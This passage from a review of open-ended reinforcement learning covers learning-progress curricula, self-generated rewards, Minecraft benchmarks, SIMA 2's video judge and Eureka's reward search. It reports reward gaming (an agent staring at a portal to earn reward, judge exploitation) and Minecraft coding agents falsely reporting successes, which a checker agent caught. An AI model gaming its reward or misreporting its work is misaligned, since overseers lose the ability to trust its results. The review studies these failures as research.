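Most methods use the absolute value of the change in success rate, so that the agent also returns to skills it is losing. If success at touching the cup fell from 0.9 to 0.7, the learning progress for that goal would be 0.2. Some researchers multiply learning progress by the failure rate, to favour goals the agent is still bad at. Pushing, with a failure rate of 0.5 and learning progress of 0.3, would then score 0.15, and touching would score 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06.

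A simpler rule than measuring learning progress is to pick goals of medium difficulty, as XLand's task filter roughly did. The main advantage of measuring progress is that it can exclude goals that seem moderately difficult but offer nothing to learn. For example, an agent whose goal is for a coin to land heads will always succeed about half the time, so its true learning progress is zero.

However, the agent has to estimate its progress from a limited number of attempts. If it tosses the coin ten times, and then ten more times, the two success rates will differ by about 0.18 on average through luck alone. Reliable estimates need many attempts at each goal, which is impractical when the goal space is large. To avoid this problem, earlier methods had experts sort the goals into groups, then measured progress for each group.

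In *MAGELLAN*, Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to make the estimates instead. Their agent acts in Little-Zoo, a text-only world where it can pick up objects and combine them to grow plants and animals. Each goal pairs an instruction with a starting scene, and most pairs are impossible, often for reasons that aren't obvious. For example, the agent can't grow a lion in a scene without water, because it has to grow plants first and they need water.

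The main experiment used 25,000 goals in the following proportions:

| Type of goal | Share | Number of goals |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Impossible | 80% | 20,000 |
| Grasp an object | 16% | 4,000 |
| Grow a plant | 3.2% | 800 |
| Grow a herbivore | 0.7% | 175 |
| Grow a carnivore | 0.1% | 25 |

Training lasted 500,000 attempts. An agent that picked goals at random would use about 400,000 of them on impossible goals and only about 500 on carnivores. Testing every goal once would take 25,000 attempts, or 5 percent of the run, and a single attempt gives little information about a goal's success rate.

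MAGELLAN starts with two copies of a small language model. One learns to act in Little-Zoo, while the other learns from the outcomes of recent attempts to predict the agent's chance of success at a given goal. MAGELLAN also keeps older versions of the predictor and estimates learning progress as the difference between the current prediction and an older one. The agent picks some goals in proportion to this estimate and the rest at random. The random share starts at 100% and falls to 20%.

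This saves attempts because a language model represents similar goals in similar ways. When the agent succeeds at growing one carnivore, the predictor also raises its estimates for the others, including some the agent has never tried.

Gaven and colleagues trained an agent eight times with each method. MAGELLAN's agent reached a success rate of at least 90 percent on all four types of possible goal. An agent that tracked its progress on each goal separately never mastered the goals involving carnivores, and one that picked goals at random also fell short. But an agent that used groups of goals made by experts learned faster than MAGELLAN's. The experts had put all the impossible goals into one group, which made them easy to avoid. The researchers expected this method to fail completely if the groups mixed possible and impossible goals.

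MAGELLAN also predicted success well on goals the agent hadn't practised. Its predicted success rates were off by 0.11 on average, compared with 0.09 for the expert groups and 0.53 for the method that tracked each goal separately, which gave every new goal a success rate of zero. MAGELLAN's error was larger for carnivore goals, at 0.30. In another test, the researchers replaced every goal partway through training. If the agent was learning carnivore goals at the time, MAGELLAN guided it to the new ones about as well as the expert groups did. If the agent wasn't making progress on any goal, it found new goals to learn sooner with the expert groups.

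This spares experts the work of sorting goals, but Little-Zoo still came with a list of goals and a success check for each one. Gaven and colleagues also advise against extending their findings to real-world settings, because they used only small language models in a tightly controlled environment.

### A network that produces new rewards

In *Open-Ended Reinforcement Learning with Neural Reward Functions*, Meier and Mujika (2022) used a neural network, rather than a list of goals, to compute the reward from the agent's current observation. Whenever the agent has learned to earn the reward, the program changes the network so that the agent has to learn something else.

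To change the reward, the program first runs the current policy and stores what the agent observes as negative examples. The agent then acts at random for a fixed number of steps, and the program stores those observations as positive examples. The program trains the network to return a for the positive examples and −a for the negative examples from this and all earlier rounds, where a is a fixed positive number. A new policy then learns to maximise the new reward, with any negative values set to zero.

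The training formula determines which observations earn something. Let p, n and m be the shares of an observation among the positive examples, the new negative examples and the archive. If the network could fit every observation separately, its error would be smallest with a reward of

a(p − n − m) / (p + n + m)

An observation that occurs only among the positive examples gets the full reward a, while one equally common in all three sets gets −a/3, which becomes zero. The reward therefore moves to places the agent can reach by accident from where it already goes, but doesn't yet visit on purpose.

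Meier and Mujika first tried this in a maze of 32 by 32 squares with a zone where most moves send the agent back to the start. They calculated that an agent moving at random would need about 7 × 10²⁷ attempts to reach the far corner. Their agent got there by following a sequence of about 40 rewards, each a little further along than the last.

The later rewards were too hard to learn from scratch, so each new policy built on the previous one. It inherited the old policy's learned features and the old estimates of how promising each state was, and the old policy controlled the start of each attempt. When the researchers removed any one of these three aids, the agent got stuck after about 19 to 29 rewards on average.

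The same method taught a simulated humanoid to hop forward on one leg and a two-legged "half-cheetah" to do front flips. In the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where random play rarely achieves anything, the agent learned to kill an enemy, pick up a key and open a door without seeing the game's score. After a few hundred rewards, it had reached the fourth room.

No designer had to think of flips or keys beforehand, so this approach comes much closer than XLand to producing new kinds of goal. It can still get stuck on one line of development because each reward builds on the previous one. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, for example, the agent explored only one of the two exits from the first room. Like XLand's rewards, its rewards can't depend on the order of events unless the observations record that order.

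### Testing skills on tasks the agent didn't choose

An autotelic agent can master all its own goals and still be unable to do anything its owner wants. Baldassarre, Duro and colleagues (2024), in *Purpose for Open-Ended Learning Robots*, describe a test with two phases. In the *intrinsic phase*, the robot explores freely without an assigned task. In the *extrinsic phase*, it has to carry out tasks drawn at random from those a user might set in the same environment. The best robot is the one whose exploration leaves it with the settings

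θ* = arg max E[R(g)]

where θ stands for everything the robot can learn, g is a randomly drawn task, R(g) measures how well the robot does it, and E is the average over tasks and attempts.

Meier and Mujika tried a limited version of this test with a single task, running. After their agents had learned 50 skills, they used the simulator's reward, without further training, to find the skill that came closest to running. The humanoid's best skill scored 9,092 on average. An agent trained directly on that reward took about 55 million steps to match that score.

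The half-cheetah's best skill, by contrast, scored 1,094, which direct training matched in 340,000 steps. The scores also varied so much between runs that their standard deviation exceeded their average. The comparison leaves out the training steps used to learn the 50 skills. The humanoid result suggests that free exploration can prepare an agent for a difficult task, but one task is not a representative sample of what users might want.

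A good sample is also hard to define, because an agent's score depends on how the evaluator weights the goals. If every goal in Little-Zoo counts equally, the best possible score is 20 percent, since the other 80 percent are impossible. An agent that can only grasp objects gets 16 percent, or four-fifths of the maximum. If the four types of possible goal count equally instead, the same agent gets 25 percent out of a possible 100.

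R(g) also requires a success check for each task in the extrinsic phase. Somebody has to write these checks, but they can do it after the agent has learned and only for the sampled tasks. Colas and colleagues regard performance on these tasks as a useful substitute for the evaluation they would prefer, in which people set goals for the trained agent and look for whatever it does well. That evaluation could reveal skills that no prepared test would include, but it takes time and its results depend on the judge.

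### What designers still write

Engineers still define most goal spaces and rewards, even when the agent computes its own reward. *Intrinsically Motivated Exploration of Learned Goal Spaces* (Laversanne-Finot, Péré and Oudeyer, 2021) shows that a goal space can also be learned from experience, using a six-jointed robot arm that plays with a ball. They point out that an engineered goal space limits an agent's autonomy, because each new environment needs another one. Raw camera images would make poor goals, since two images of a ball in the same place can differ in many irrelevant details. The researchers therefore trained a network to compress images into a few numbers. A goal is a point in this compressed space, and the reward increases as the outcome gets closer to that point. The arm explored its surroundings better with these goals than by making random movements.

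The researchers didn't have to write code to find the ball, but they did choose the compression method and the distance formula, and the network needed example images before the arm could set any goals. If the compressed numbers captured the lighting better than the ball's position, the arm could come close to its goal, as measured by the formula, without putting the ball in the right place.

| System | What designers supplied | What the agent learned |
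| --- | --- | --- |
| MAGELLAN | Goals, success checks, the rule for picking goals | A policy and predictions of its own success |
| Neural reward functions | Observations, the rule for changing the reward | A series of rewards and policies |
| Robot arm with a ball | Camera images, compression method, distance formula | A goal space and ways to reach its goals |

The choice of observations can matter as much as a hand-written reward. Some earlier methods reward an agent for developing skills that a classifier can tell apart. If the agent's observations contain dozens of measurements, it can make its skills distinguishable by varying a few of them while behaving almost the same way. Meier and Mujika report this for one such method, DIAYN, on a simulated four-legged robot. On a measure of how well the learned skills control the robot's forward speed, DIAYN scored 0.07 with all the measurements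 and 1.12 when researchers restricted it to the robot's velocity. Meier and Mujika's own method scored 1.33 without that restriction.

However, the agent needed help in *Montezuma's Revenge*, where it first learned to lose all its lives. Random play often loses a life, so positive examples with fewer lives kept appearing, and once the counter reached zero, all later positive examples had zero lives too. The agent then spent the first 100 to 200 steps of each attempt dying, and explored with no lives to spare. Meier and Mujika removed the life counter from the image. The reward had worked as they designed it, but a person who knew the game had to recognize that this kind of novelty was worthless.

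An agent that draws its goals from past experience can also rarely aim for anything outside the range of what it has already encountered. Colas and colleagues describe a program called IMAGINE that uses language to get past this limit. It recombines the words of goals it knows into new goals, so an agent that knows about growing red plants and grasping blue animals could try to grow a blue animal. It learns its reward function from descriptions of what it did while exploring, so it still needs a source for those descriptions.

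### Useless and harmful skills

A household robot driven by curiosity could spend a month learning things its user doesn't need, such as how cutlery sounds when it falls down the stairs. Baldassarre and colleagues argue that this problem has stayed mostly hidden because researchers test such robots in simple laboratories. When there are only a few objects and few things to do with them, whatever the robot learns will probably match what a user later asks for. A home offers practically unlimited things to learn, so the robot may never learn the useful ones. It might also look through someone's bag, break fragile objects or enter a room that is off limits.

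Their answer, in a paper since retitled *The Autonomy-Alignment Problem in Open-Ended Learning Robots*, is to let the robot choose its own goals but give it a *purpose*. A purpose is what the designer or user wants, in terms general enough to apply anywhere. The robot's internal version of it is a *desire*, and a *goal* is what satisfies the desire in a particular place. They use the example of sorting fruit:

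| | First home | Second home |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Purpose, held by the user | Fruit sorted into different containers | Fruit sorted into different containers |
| Desire, held by the robot | Fruit sorted into different containers | Fruit sorted into different containers |
| Goal | Bananas in a basket, pineapples in a case | Apples in a pot, pears on a plate |

The robot explores each kitchen to find the fruit, the containers and the arrangements that would satisfy its desire. It then gives itself a reward of 1 when it observes one of these arrangements and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to write a reward for bananas in a basket or know in advance that the second home has pears.

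For this to work, the robot and the user must count the same arrangements as sorted. If the robot classes tomatoes as fruit and the user doesn't, it may reward itself for putting them with the plums. Baldassarre and colleagues consider three ways to give the robot its desire. Designers can build it in, but they may get it wrong. The user can explain it in words, but these are often ambiguous. The robot can also infer it from arrangements the user has approved, but this takes the user's time and the robot may generalise wrongly. These difficulties are familiar from reward design, although one successful purpose would cover many goals.

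The framework also separates two things a user might mean. Suppose a robot has to put four kinds of fruit into four containers, one kind in each, which it can do in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways. If the user just wants a tidy kitchen, the robot only needs to manage one of these reliably. A user who plans to ask for particular arrangements later needs it to manage all 24, and mastering only one would score about 4 percent. In the second case, free exploration is useful because it prepares the robot for requests nobody has made yet, while the purpose limits its practice to fruit.

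To prevent harm, designers can build in permanent desires, which Baldassarre and colleagues call needs, and give bad outcomes a negative value. Each desire also has a priority, which multiplies its value when desires compete. In their main example, a robot has a need to keep its battery charged, with a priority of 2, and its user wants it to visit a person during the day, with a priority of 10. The robot keeps visiting and risks running out of power, and at night it sometimes wanders up to the person while they sleep. The user then lowers the priority of visits to 5 and gives night visits a negative value. After that, the robot recharges when necessary and lets the person sleep.

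If the robot picks the desire with the higher product of priority and value, it will initially recharge only when recharging is worth more than five times as much as a visit. After the change, recharging needs to be worth only two and a half times as much. The user finds the priorities by watching the robot misbehave and adjusting them, the same trial-and-error method that worked badly for so many participants in Hungry-Thirsty. A household user is unlikely to do better than those participants, who had studied reinforcement learning.

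The illustration is also hypothetical. Baldassarre and colleagues contribute definitions, formulas and a list of open problems, including how to align desires with purposes and how to turn them into goals in a new place. They didn't build a robot that sorts fruit this way or compare a robot that has a purpose with one that explores freely. The two-phase test would suit that comparison, with fruit-sorting tasks in unfamiliar kitchens and a count of what each robot broke while exploring.

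Two of the same researchers later co-wrote *Acceptable Misalignment* (van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues, 2026), which argues that nobody can fully align an open-ended robot with human values, partly because people disagree about those values and change them over time. The researchers aim instead to limit the harm from misalignment. They compare the problem to building a playground, where children will fall whatever the builders do, so the builders keep the climbing frames low and the ground soft. Likewise, a robot that teaches itself to sort fruit could start with plastic bowls, which are less likely to break if it drops them.

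## Game worlds without a reward: Minecraft and SIMA 2

An agent that sets its own goals still needs a way to tell whether it has reached them. Minecraft, a video game in which players dig, craft and build in a world of blocks, rarely provides one. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2022) note in *MineDojo* that the game has no specific reward to maximise and no fixed storyline to follow. One player may hunt for diamonds while another builds a castle, and the game has no score to rank the two. Researchers who train agents in Minecraft have written rewards by hand, learned them from videos of people playing, and asked language models to judge success.

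### Milestones on the way to a diamond

The MineRL competitions, which began in 2019, asked teams to train an agent to obtain one diamond. The agent starts with no items, at a random place in a random world. It sees a 64-by-64-pixel image and a list of the items it holds, and it has 15 minutes, or 18,000 steps. To mine a diamond, it needs an iron pickaxe, which it can make only after obtaining a long series of other items. *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning through Learning from Demonstrations in Minecraft* (2020) calls naive exploration "practically infeasible" for this task.

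The organisers therefore rewarded the steps along the way. According to *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the first step earns 1, the reward doubles from one step to the next, and the diamond is worth four times the step before it. In the full schedule, two pairs of items share a value:

| Item | Reward for the first one | Main use |
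| --- | --- | --- |
| Log | 1 | Planks |
| Planks | 2 | Sticks and a crafting table |
| Stick | 4 | Tool handles |
| Crafting table | 4 | Making pickaxes and a furnace |
| Wooden pickaxe | 8 | Mining stone |
| Cobblestone | 16 | Furnace and stone pickaxe |
| Furnace | 32 | Smelting iron |
| Stone pickaxe | 32 | Mining iron ore |
| Iron ore | 64 | Iron ingots |
| Iron ingot | 128 | Iron pickaxe |
| Iron pickaxe | 256 | Mining diamonds |
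| Diamond | 1,024 | The goal |

An agent that completes the list earns 1,571, and one that gets everything except the diamond earns 547. The agent never sees this table, but the rewards lead it along a route that somebody who knew the game had already worked out.

The schedule ignores quantities. A stone pickaxe takes three cobblestones and a furnace takes eight more, but the schedule rewards only the first one. *SEIHAI* (2021), which describes a competition entry, points out that this makes the reward even sparser. Rewarding every cobblestone would be worse, because the agent could mine stone for the whole 15 minutes, much as the boat in CoastRunners kept circling its lagoon. *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Tricks for Video Games* (2021) instead rewards each item until the agent has as many as it needs. This solves both problems, but the designer has to know the recipes as well as the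 order in which to get the items.

*The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) reports that no team obtained a diamond in 2019, even with the milestones, though many made good progress. The competition allowed 8 million steps of experience, which is few for reinforcement learning. Other researchers later trained a program, DreamerV3, to collect diamonds without human demonstrations.

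Errors in this kind of reward are fairly easy to find. The game keeps an exact list of what the agent holds, so designers can check whether it has a diamond and see which milestone it fails to reach. But the schedule gives no reward for anything the designers didn't list, such as shearing a sheep or building a house.

### Tasks with and without a success check

Fan and colleagues built MineDojo, a collection of more than 3,000 Minecraft tasks, and divided nearly all of them into two groups. The 1,581 *programmatic* tasks each have a success check that reads the game state. The researchers generated these tasks from templates for surviving, harvesting, making tools and fighting, so a few rules cover many tasks, as in XLand. They wrote shaped rewards for only a small subset because of the work involved.

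The 1,560 *creative* tasks have no such check. The researchers thought of 216 themselves, took 1,042 from YouTube tutorials and got 302 from GPT-3, an early large language model. One is to build a haunted house with a zombie inside. Others, such as finding an ocean, are easy for a person to judge but hard for a program, because the simulator has no record of where the oceans are in a randomly generated world and searching every block would take too long.

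For these tasks, Fan and colleagues trained a model called MineCLIP to measure how well a video matches a description. They collected more than 730,000 narrated Minecraft videos and extracted 640,000 short clips, each paired with what the narrator was saying at the time. During training, MineCLIP learned to give matching pairs higher scores than mismatched ones. It then produces a reward as follows:

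1. One network converts the goal, such as "shear a sheep", into a list of numbers.
2. Another network does the same for the last 16 images the agent saw.
3. MineCLIP compares the video with the goal and with some wrong descriptions, such as "milk a cow", and calculates the probability P that the goal is the right one.
4. If there are N descriptions in total, the reward is max(P − 1/N, 0).

With four descriptions, a random guess would be right a quarter of the time, so the reward is P minus 0.25, with a minimum of zero. A probability of 0.7 gives a reward of 0.45, and a probability of 0.2 gives none. When the researchers used P itself as the reward, success at hunting a cow fell from 83.5 percent to zero.

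### How well the learned reward worked

Fan and colleagues compared MineCLIP with hand-written shaping on eight programmatic tasks. For milking a cow, the hand-written reward was 200 for the milk, plus a bonus whenever the agent got closer to a cow than at any earlier point in that attempt, so walking back and forth earned nothing extra. The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded. For MineCLIP, it uses whichever of two versions did better on most of these tasks.

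| Task | MineCLIP plus success check | Hand-written shaping | Success check alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Milk a cow | 64.5 | 62.8 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a cow | 83.5 | 48.3 | 0.3 |
| Shear a sheep | 12.1 | 52.3 | 0.0 |
| Hunt a sheep | 8.1 | 41.9 | 0.3 |
| Fight a spider | 80.5 | 87.5 | 47.8 |
| Fight a zombie | 47.3 | 49.8 | 8.8 |
| Fight a zombie pigman | 1.6 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| Fight an Enderman | 0.0 | 0.3 | 0.0 |

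On average, agents succeeded 37 percent of the time with MineCLIP, 45 percent with hand-written shaping and 7 percent with the success check alone. Fan and colleagues call the first two comparable because a statistical test found no significant difference (p = 0.40). With only eight tasks, that test could easily miss a real difference, and agents succeeded more than four times as often with the hand-written reward on both sheep tasks. But MineCLIP recovered most of the benefit of shaping without anyone writing a distance formula for cows. The agents also received the success check as a reward on these eight tasks, so MineCLIP didn't replace it.

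A poor learned reward can be worse than no learned reward. Fan and colleagues also tried CLIP, OpenAI's general model for matching images with text, which had not been trained on their Minecraft videos. Agents that used CLIP failed at all eight tasks, including the spider fight, where agents trained with only the success check succeeded in nearly half of their attempts. They suspect that CLIP's scores misled the agents because Minecraft's blocky animals look too different from real ones.

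MineCLIP had its own loophole. When the goal was to find a stationary object, such as a portal, the agent could learn to stare at it from a distance without moving closer. A good view of the portal kept P high, so the agent kept earning rewards. For these tasks, the researchers switched to rewarding the change in P:

r_t = P_t − P_{t−1}

An agent that stands still and stares now earns nothing after the first look. The new formula has the form of potential-based shaping with γ = 1, except that the creative tasks have no separate success reward to add it to. It also didn't suit every task, and the agent trained with it milked a cow in only 7.6 percent of attempts.

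On the four creative tasks, MineCLIP provided the whole reward and also classified each attempt as a success or failure. By that measure, the agents dug holes 91.6 percent of the time and laid carpets 97.6 percent of the time. To test these classifications, Fan and colleagues had people select 100 successful and 100 failed attempts for each task. MineCLIP's F1 scores, which account for both missed and false successes and reach 100 when there are no mistakes, ranged from 97.4 to 100. The original CLIP scored only 48.7 on finding a portal.

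These are good scores, but half the attempts in the test were successes. The carpet task's 97.4 corresponds to about five mistakes in 200 attempts. If all five were failures that MineCLIP accepted, it would accept 5 percent of failures. If a beginner succeeds in one attempt out of 100, then out of 10,000 attempts MineCLIP would accept at most 100 real successes and about 495 failures, so about five in six accepted attempts would be failures. An agent in training also repeats whatever earns a reward, so it may find mistakes in MineCLIP's judgments that a prepared set of attempts doesn't reveal.

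MineCLIP can score any goal someone can type, which neither the diamond schedule nor XLand's vocabulary allows. Fan and colleagues tested their agent on two tasks it hadn't practised, hunting a pig and collecting spider string. It succeeded less than 2 percent of the time at first, but after a little more training with MineCLIP's reward it reached 46 and 36.5 percent, respectively. These tasks resemble the ones it had already learned. A haunted house is harder to score, because 16 images may not show all the rooms, let alone whether it looks haunted.

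### A language model as teacher and examiner

*Voyager* (2023) describes an agent that uses the language model GPT-4 both to choose tasks and to decide whether it has completed them. The *automatic curriculum* is a prompt that gives GPT-4 the agent's current situation and its past successes and failures, and asks for a suitable next task. GPT-4 then writes a program that controls the player to carry out the task. In the self-verification step, another call to GPT-4 acts as a critic and judges whether the task is complete. According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), the agent retries failed tasks using the critic's feedback and saves successful programs in a "skill library" for later use.

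Voyager improves by saving programs and building on them, not by training a policy with reward. GPT-4 itself doesn't change. The critic's verdict acts partly like a reward, since it determines which programs the agent keeps and when it moves on to the next task. If the verdict is wrong, the agent may save a faulty program.

In an ablation, which removes one part of a system to see what it contributes, the agent without self-verification discovered 73 percent fewer kinds of item. This is strong evidence that the critic was useful, because the item count comes from the game and doesn't depend on the critic's judgement. But it doesn't show how often the critic was right. In one known mistake, the critic didn't recognise spider string as a sign that the agent had killed a spider. The curriculum also made mistakes, such as proposing a copper sword, which didn't exist in the game.

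The critic can assess an unforeseen task if the evidence is available as text. A list of items is enough to confirm that the agent has made a pickaxe, but it reveals little about whether a house has a roof. *VoyagerVision* cites this limitation as a reason Voyager's curriculum focuses on collecting resources, and extends the system to use images.

### Beating the game

MineDojo gave one task its own category: starting with nothing and defeating the Ender Dragon, Minecraft's final boss. Fan and colleagues called this a "moonshot" in 2022. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes how four copies of a general-purpose coding agent did this in 27 hours and 14 minutes on the game's Easy setting, after writing 2,783 programs and dying 605 times.

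The researchers gave the agents the objective in a single paragraph, without milestones or a strategy. The agents themselves worked out a route of at least thirteen steps, each depending on earlier ones. They fought the dragon for hours before one of them found that crystals on the surrounding pillars kept restoring its health. As with Voyager, they played by writing programs, and no reward changed the underlying model during the run.

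The agents sometimes reported successes that hadn't happened. One agent's program announced a success in the game's chat, and the agent retracted it two minutes later. Another agent burned to death and one second later reported that it had returned with twelve units of blaze powder. A teammate noticed the contradiction. A fifth agent, which didn't play, checked the players' claims against the records. The final victory could be confirmed without any agent's report because the game server logs the dragon's defeat.

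This run is an impressive counterexample to the idea that agents need hand-made hints for long tasks. A sufficiently capable model can get those hints from what it already knows, and people have written a great deal about Minecraft. The run is less informative about success checks, though, because the game can verify exactly whether the dragon was defeated. If the goal had been to build a convincing haunted house, the server log couldn't have shown whether the agents had succeeded.

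### SIMA 2's tasks and scores

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) returns to training a policy, with a language model supplying the reward. SIMA 2 is a version of DeepMind's Gemini model that plays 3D games as a person would, looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. It learned first from recordings of human players and then by reinforcement learning on tasks where a program checked for success.

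Evaluators can rarely read a commercial game's internal state, so many of their programmed checks look for text on the screen. In the first SIMA project, a check could succeed as soon as the right text appeared. For many tasks, the team now requires the text to stay on the screen for several seconds, which makes accidental successes less likely. For tasks that no program can check, five people rate each video, because raters don't always agree.

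SIMA 2 transferred some of its skills to games it had never trained on. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 MineDojo categories, compared with two for its predecessor. To improve further in a new game, it used a loop that needs neither human demonstrations nor programmed checks:

1. A Gemini model looks at the current situation and proposes a task that the agent can probably do.
2. SIMA 2 attempts it.
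3. Another Gemini model watches the video and gives a score from 0 to 100, using a rubric, a written list of what to look for. The rubric covers whether the agent completed the task and whether it avoided unnecessary actions. A score of 50 or more counts as success.
4. SIMA 2 trains on the scored attempts, and the loop repeats.

The task-setter can also see which skills score badly and assign more practice on them, or favour tasks that offer learning progress.

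The team tried this in ASKA, a Viking survival game. They first used a fixed set of tasks, such as gathering berries or putting out a campfire, to test the scoring without the task-setter. SIMA 2 initially succeeded at fewer than a quarter of them. After several rounds of training, it scored above 50 on all of them, and its average score was higher than that of people who had played ASKA for several hours.

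However, the same Gemini judge produced both the training scores and these results. The agent had practised satisfying the rubric, while the human players had just played the game, so the comparison probably overstates the agent's ability relative to people. The researchers adjusted the rubric until its scores agreed with human preferences on a small set of paired videos, but they give no error rate for the judge. For example, the judge might accept an agent that stands near a campfire as the flames move out of view.

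A second experiment offers better evidence. The task-setter chose the practice tasks and was prompted to focus on skills that help a player advance. SIMA 2 had struggled with ASKA's crafting menu but learned to use it after the task-setter assigned more practice. The researchers then gave the trained agent step-by-step instructions in a new game. It got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour. Building a shelter in the game requires the right materials and actions, so it is hard to attribute this progress to a lenient judge.

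A model may be able to judge a task that it can't do. Without training on gameplay, Gemini Pro succeeded at only 7 percent of the team's programmed tasks, and the smaller model that they built SIMA 2 from succeeded at 3.2 percent. But recognising a lit campfire in a video is easier than finding wood and working the menus to build one. This difference in difficulty makes the approach plausible, though it may be smaller for tasks where success is hard to see.

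### Training in generated worlds

The SIMA Team also ran the loop in worlds generated by Genie 3, a neural network that produces an explorable scene from a description or an image and updates it as the agent moves. The scene is only a stream of images, so no program can look up the position of a lollipop in it. A judge that works from video is therefore especially useful.

The agent practised in city scenes, mostly on finding and reaching things, such as a lollipop in a candy store. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. They also rose on most of the test tasks, such as reaching a red mushroom, which took place in natural scenes it hadn't practised in. This suggests that it learned something general about navigation. But the same judge scored the test, so the gains could also come from a habit that exploits the judge's mistakes and carries over to new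 scenes. Human ratings of a sample of the test videos would help to show whether the agent had learned a real skill.

In principle, the judge can score any task that someone can describe and a video can show, including tasks the task-setter invents during training. This range is much broader than a list of items or a fixed vocabulary, but the experiments covered only a small part of it. The team also says that SIMA 2 has a short memory and still struggles with very long tasks and with checking whether it has reached its goal.

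DeepMind has since improved the worlds. *Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) introduced a successor to Genie 3 in October 2026, with sound and more advanced physics. SIMA 2 was still the company's current agent of this kind in August, when *From Atari to EVE Online* (Moufarek and Bolton, 2026) described plans for research in EVE Online, a space game whose players have run its economy and fought over its territory for more than 20 years. The work will begin in an offline copy of the game. The researchers want agents that can plan over weeks, months or years. A judge would need far more than a short video to decide whether such a long plan was working.

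## Language models that write rewards and tasks: Eureka and OMNI-EPIC

SIMA 2's judge scores behaviour from video. A language model can instead write the reward function as a program, which takes little compute to run over millions of training steps. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to write rewards for 29 simulated tasks with ten kinds of robot, including four-legged walkers, a drone and pairs of five-fingered hands. It compared these rewards with those written by hand by the researchers who designed the tasks.

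### How Eureka writes a reward

GPT-4 receives a short description of the task, such as "To make the humanoid run as fast as possible", and the part of the simulator's code that defines what the robot can observe. It sees no example rewards. The search then goes as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward programs. Each returns a total and the separate value of every term in it.
2. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm trains a policy with each program that runs without errors.
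3. A metric that people have supplied scores the trained policies, and Eureka keeps the best program.
4. Eureka summarises how the metric and each reward term changed during training.
5. GPT-4 receives the best program, the summary and some general advice, and writes 16 new programs.

The advice is the same for every task. For example, if a reward term barely changes during training, the agent isn't learning to improve it, so GPT-4 should rescale, rewrite or remove it. A search lasts five rounds of 16 reward programs each, and Ma and colleagues ran five searches per task, for up to 400 programs. Each search took less than a day on a machine with eight A100 graphics processors.

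One published example rewards a hand for turning an object. The first draft added the distance between the object and the nearest fingertip to the reward, which encouraged the hand to keep away. A later version replaced the distance d with exp(−10d), which is highest when the hand touches the object. It also subtracted a "penalty" when the object's turning speed ω went above 0.5:

penalty = exp(−5(ω − 0.5))

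Just above the threshold, the penalty is almost 1, but at a speed of 1.5 it is only about 0.007. The term therefore barely penalizes turning the object fast, despite its name. Eureka can keep a program like this because it chooses rewards by how well the trained policies score, without checking that each term works as intended.

### Comparison with expert rewards

Eureka's rewards matched or beat the experts' on 24 of the 29 tasks. This is the source of the paper's headline figure of 83 percent, which therefore includes ties. Ma and colleagues also report an average improvement of 52 percent, based on a normalised score:

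(Eureka − sparse) / |human − sparse|

Each word stands for the score after training with that reward. If the sparse reward leads to a score of 10, the expert's to 20 and Eureka's to 25, Eureka's normalised score is 1.5, which is 50 percent higher than the expert's normalised score of 1. A few results were so extreme that the researchers limited each task's score to between 0 and 3 before averaging.

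Earlier researchers had tuned the learning algorithm's settings for the experts' rewards, which favoured the experts. But Eureka could try hundreds of reward programs and choose among them using the metric that determined the final result. The comparison shows that an automated search can produce rewards as good as an expert's, but not that GPT-4 understands reward design as well as an expert does.

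The ablations support this reading. Eureka's first attempts did worse than the experts' rewards on average, but later rounds overtook them. Two rounds of 16 programs also did better than 32 first attempts, so the revisions helped. When GPT-4 saw only the metric and not the individual reward terms, the average normalised score on nine of the tasks fell by 28.6 percent. With the weaker GPT-3.5 in place of GPT-4, the results were worse but still matched or exceeded the experts' on most of those nine tasks.

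Ma and colleagues also tried starting the search from an expert's reward. On the tasks they tested, the resulting rewards did better than both the expert's reward and those from the ordinary search. They suggest that people usually know which variables matter but are less skilled at turning them into a reward. This fits the Hungry-Thirsty experiment, where most participants could rank the agent's conditions but few considered how rewards add up over time.

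### The metric that people supply

Someone had to provide a metric for each of the 29 tasks. Four examples show how simple these can be:

| Task | Metric |
| --- | --- |
| Balance a pole on a cart | How long the pole stays up |
| Run forward | Progress in each step |
| Open a cabinet | 1 if it is open past a set point, otherwise 0 |
| Pour water from a kettle into a bucket | 1 if the spout is close to the bucket, otherwise 0 |

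The kettle task's metric doesn't measure the water, so an empty kettle held over the bucket would pass. A search guided by this metric doesn't specifically favor rewards that get water into the bucket.

These metrics are also the "sparse" rewards in the comparison. Eureka therefore starts with a definition of success and searches for a reward that is easier to learn from. This is the optimal reward problem of Sorg and colleagues, with a program in place of a few numbers. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (Cardenoso and Caarls, 2025) identifies Eureka's main limitation as needing this definition to be supplied, since Eureka can refine a reward but can't determine what good performance is.

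Ma and colleagues acknowledge that a metric may not match what people want and may not exist for open-ended tasks. So when teaching a humanoid to run, they tried replacing the automatic summary with a person's written comments. Twenty people compared videos of this runner with one from the ordinary search, and a large majority preferred the new runner, although it was slightly slower. The original metric measured only forward progress, not safety or stability.

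Cardenoso and Caarls's LEARN-Opt has a language model write the metrics as well as the reward functions. The model works from a description of the robot and its objective, and the program uses the metrics to rank the trained policies. They report results comparable to or better than Eureka's, but the average reward function in their searches failed, so they needed several runs to find a good one. When most candidates are bad, the outcome depends heavily on the ranking, and therefore on the metrics the language model wrote.

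### Better searches and video judges

Eureka passes only the best program to the next round. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RF-Agent*, keep every reward in a tree, so the search can return to an idea that initially scored badly. A language model creates new rewards by changing a term, adjusting the weights, combining good programs, reviewing a sequence of earlier revisions or trying something deliberately different. To decide which reward to develop next, RF-Agent calculates

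(Q − Q_min) / (Q_max − Q_min) + λ[√(2 log(N_parent + 1) / N) + v]

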